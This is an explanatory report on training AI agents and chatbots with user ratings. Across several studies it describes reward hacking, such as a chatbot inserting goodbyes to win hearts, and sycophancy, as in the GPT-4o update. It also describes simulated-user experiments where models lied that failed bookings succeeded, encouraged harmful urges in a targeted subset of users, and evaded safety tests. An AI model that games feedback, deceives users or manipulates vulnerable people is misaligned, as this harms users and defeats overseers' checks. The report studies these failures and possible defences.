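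Suppose a player would typically earn 10 points from some moment onwards with the original agent, but earns 13 after the new agent comes to help, a gain of 3. If positive gains in that situation average 2, the agent's action gets 1 point of extra credit. The training algorithm doubles this extra credit and adds it to the credit for winning.

A program that imitates human play stood in for the human during training. Half of the training games had only agents, to preserve the agent's ability to win. Gao and colleagues then had the 30 players each play 20 matches alongside either the original agents or the new ones, without telling them which. Half of the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. After each match, they rated their teammates from 1 to 5.

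| Measure | Top 1%: original | Top 1%: new | Top 30%: original | Top 30%: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Player's highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Rating: helped me reach my goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| Rating: gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Rating: overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

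For the last two questions, a rating of 3 meant that playing with the agent was about as good as playing with human teammates. Players clearly preferred the new agents, even though they won slightly less often with them and earned $5 per match plus $2 for each win. The drop in wins could be due to chance, but simulated matches also showed a small drop.

The players' own results improved along with the ratings, so the agents had done more than change how people saw them. However, Gao and colleagues asked people what they wanted, trained the agents on a measure of it and used the ratings only as a test, so the agents had no chance to learn tricks that raise ratings. They also told players in the instructions that their teammates would help them reach their individual goals, which may have made that help easier to notice.

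A designer who does train on ratings could use the same subtraction. If a model predicted how a particular player would rate the original agent, the designer could reward the new agent only for the amount by which its rating exceeded that prediction. The player's generosity or good mood would then add less to the reward.

### Learning team behaviour from comparisons

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) used a more direct method in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*. A person works with the agent, then compares pairs of recordings of the team's behaviour. The agent uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn a reward from these comparisons, as in Christiano and colleagues' work, except that the person judging is also one of the players.

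In the training experiments, programs played the human's part and made the comparisons. The tasks were driving on a highway and moving simulated robots whose joints the "human" and the agent shared. The agent learned best when its partner always followed the same policy and the agent could observe that policy throughout training. It did worse when the partner alternated among three policies, and much worse when it had to guess its partner's actions at random. This makes sense because a preference for one recording over another depends on what both players did. If the agent is wrong about its partner's half, it can learn little about its own half from the comparison.

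Bhambri and colleagues did recruit 20 people, but for a separate study in which nobody trained an agent. Participants made soup in a version of *Overcooked*, once with a fixed plan and once while deciding for themselves how to work with a helper agent. Everyone finished with the fixed plan. Without it, all ten people who fetched their own bowl finished, but only two of the six who took the bowl from the passing station did. People also took twice as long without the plan (93 seconds against 46) and reported more frustration. Some of that difference must come from having to make a plan. The study is a good reason to care how much people have to adapt to an agent, but it doesn't show that training an agent on people's comparisons would reduce how much they have to adapt.

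The restaurant telephone agent provides better evidence from real people's answers, because training it on callers' reports of success worked well. Callers reported whether they had found the information they wanted, and the agent's charm is less likely to affect that answer than a rating of how much they liked the agent.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

The more weight Han and colleagues put on predicted hearts when training Meta's chatbot, the lower it scored on helpfulness, as measured by a reward model based on annotators' preferences.

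| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in consecutive replies. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

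The goodbyes, the most obvious exploit, can't explain most of the gain. If replies with "bye" get twice as many hearts, making them 2.1 percentage points more common should raise hearts by about 2%, but hearts rose by 28%. More of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. Many users may sincerely prefer that tone. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a cheerful wrong answer could have scored as well as a cheerful correct one.

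### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update released on April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

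The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

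User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI judges small trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people in this one seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. Because thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the trial, a flaw in them could distort the training and then go unnoticed in the trial.

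Thumbs ratings cover single replies, while a questionnaire at the end of a session covers the whole interaction. The same thing could easily happen with session ratings, though, because a person whose agent has agreed with them for half an hour may well report a good experience.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced much worse behaviour in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play users who gave it a thumbs up or down. They retrained the model on this feedback after each batch of conversations.

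In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs, and approved when the model encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these urges.

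The most worrying result came from a version in which only 2% of users approved of such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would be hard to spot in the average rating. If bad advice raised those users' ratings from 1 to 5, the average would rise by just 0.08, which would look like a slight improvement.

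Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to approve of bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It does show that a model trained with a fairly simple method can learn to identify such users and treat them differently. The models tested are now very old, but there is little reason to expect more capable models to be worse at identifying these users.

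### What real users reward

Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of what real people reward, and they point in different directions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. A language model flagged those with a moderate or severe potential for "disempowerment", in which Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing messages to a partner that the user sends word for word. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs up more often than average.

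The data don't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval, because people choose whether to rate and these users never saw a more cautious reply to the same request. Someone who asks for a finished message may just be pleased to get one. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model of the kind used in training. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then had the model pick the best reply to each. Its picks were about as likely to be disempowering as the replies overall.

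In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) varied how sycophantic a chatbot was. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. For a version told to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points.

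Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful (p < 0.01) and less enjoyable (p < 0.05). They were also less willing to use it for a later decision, though the evidence was weak (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, ratings rise with flattery only up to a point, which would limit how sycophantic an agent can become from training on ratings.

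That limit may not hold everywhere. People deciding how to invest want information, while people describing a quarrel may want somebody to take their side. A model told to be sycophantic may also flatter clumsily, whereas training on ratings would keep only the kinds of flattery that people liked.

### Mixing ratings with task measures

In the kitchen example, the designer could add a bonus to the rating for each extra soup. Any bonus above 0.3 points puts the helpful policy ahead. But if the agent later finds messages that raise the rating by 1.5 points instead of 0.8, the bonus would have to exceed 1 point to keep the helpful policy ahead. A bonus that is large enough at the start of training may therefore be too small by the end.

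OpenAI's account describes this kind of failure, because the new signals diluted the one that had kept sycophancy down. At Meta, a weight of 0.1 on hearts gave a third of the gain with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, in which hearts count only when the helpfulness score is high. This keeps hearts from making up for an unhelpful answer, as they can when the two scores are simply added.

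Gao and colleagues faced the same choice between winning and the player's own goals. As they raised the weight on the player's goals, the team won less and less often, and eventually the player's MVP score fell too. They instead had the agent help with personal goals only when it estimated that the team's chances of winning were above a threshold. This works well in a game, where the agent has a reliable measure of success.

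A second measure protects only against the faults it can detect. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but the model still encouraged harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked better. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

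### Testing with a different instrument, or later

The final test should use a measure that was not used in training. If the agent was trained on answers to a satisfaction question, researchers can check recordings to see what it did, and ask new people to choose between it and the previous version. OpenAI now includes tests for sycophancy in its release process and has committed to blocking a release based on testers' concerns, even when the user trials look good.

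Standard safety tests can also miss manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed from before training. Models that had also been trained on the safety examples sometimes scored better than before, although they still manipulated users. The tests didn't include the situations in which the models had learned to misbehave. For the booking assistant, it would have been much simpler to check whether the booking existed.

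Asking for ratings later is another way to separate real benefit from a good impression. OpenAI said in its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The shopping assistants trained on judgements made after a simulated purchase show how much a delay can help.

But a delay helps only if people find out what went wrong. In the Claude data, interactions got fewer thumbs up than average when users had acted on the model's suggestions in ways they seemed to regret. Interactions in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still got more than average, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. They might give the same rating if asked again a month later.

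Companies can also track whether people come back. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A difference of 10 percentage points was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term behaviour is much harder to predict from individual replies, so it would make a noisy reward. Return visits are also a doubtful measure of benefit, because people may return to an agent they have come to depend on.

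### Letting players set the behaviour

Designers can avoid some of these problems by letting people control the agent directly. The controllable *Overcooked* partner that McDonald and Gonzalez tested learned from this reward:

Reward = game reward + Σ ωₖ × bₖ

Each bₖ records whether the agent has just taken a specific action, such as delivering a dish or putting an onion in the pot. The weights ωₖ changed at random between training rounds and were part of the agent's input, so a single policy learned many styles of play. In the experiment, players set the weights to 1 (encourage), 0 (neutral) or −1 (discourage). The reward doesn't include ratings, so the agent has no incentive to influence what people think of it.

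Part of the controllable partner's lead over the one with hidden settings could come from players being able to predict what it would do. Comparing it with the partner whose settings were visible but fixed separates predictability from control, because the two were equally predictable. Players still rated the controllable partner 0.83 points more enjoyable and 0.94 points more effective on the 21-step scale, with score held constant. When they could choose a partner for one last round, most were likely to choose the controllable one.

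In three of the five kitchens, players tended to use the controls to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings had scored as well or better and each dish earned them a bonus. McDonald and Gonzalez think players wanted a more predictable partner. Players may also have wanted to keep one of the jobs for themselves.

Some of the higher ratings may come from choosing the partner. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people's ratings of an AI partner depended on whether they had chosen to talk to an AI, although its replies did not differ significantly in empathy. To test this in the kitchen, researchers could record the settings a player chose, then later give the same player a partner with those settings but say they were picked at random. If the rating fell, the drop would be due to the lack of choice rather than the partner's behavior.

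Controls also work only for behaviour the designer anticipated. The *Overcooked* players could ask for more onions or more deliveries, but they had no setting to make their partner step aside in a corridor.
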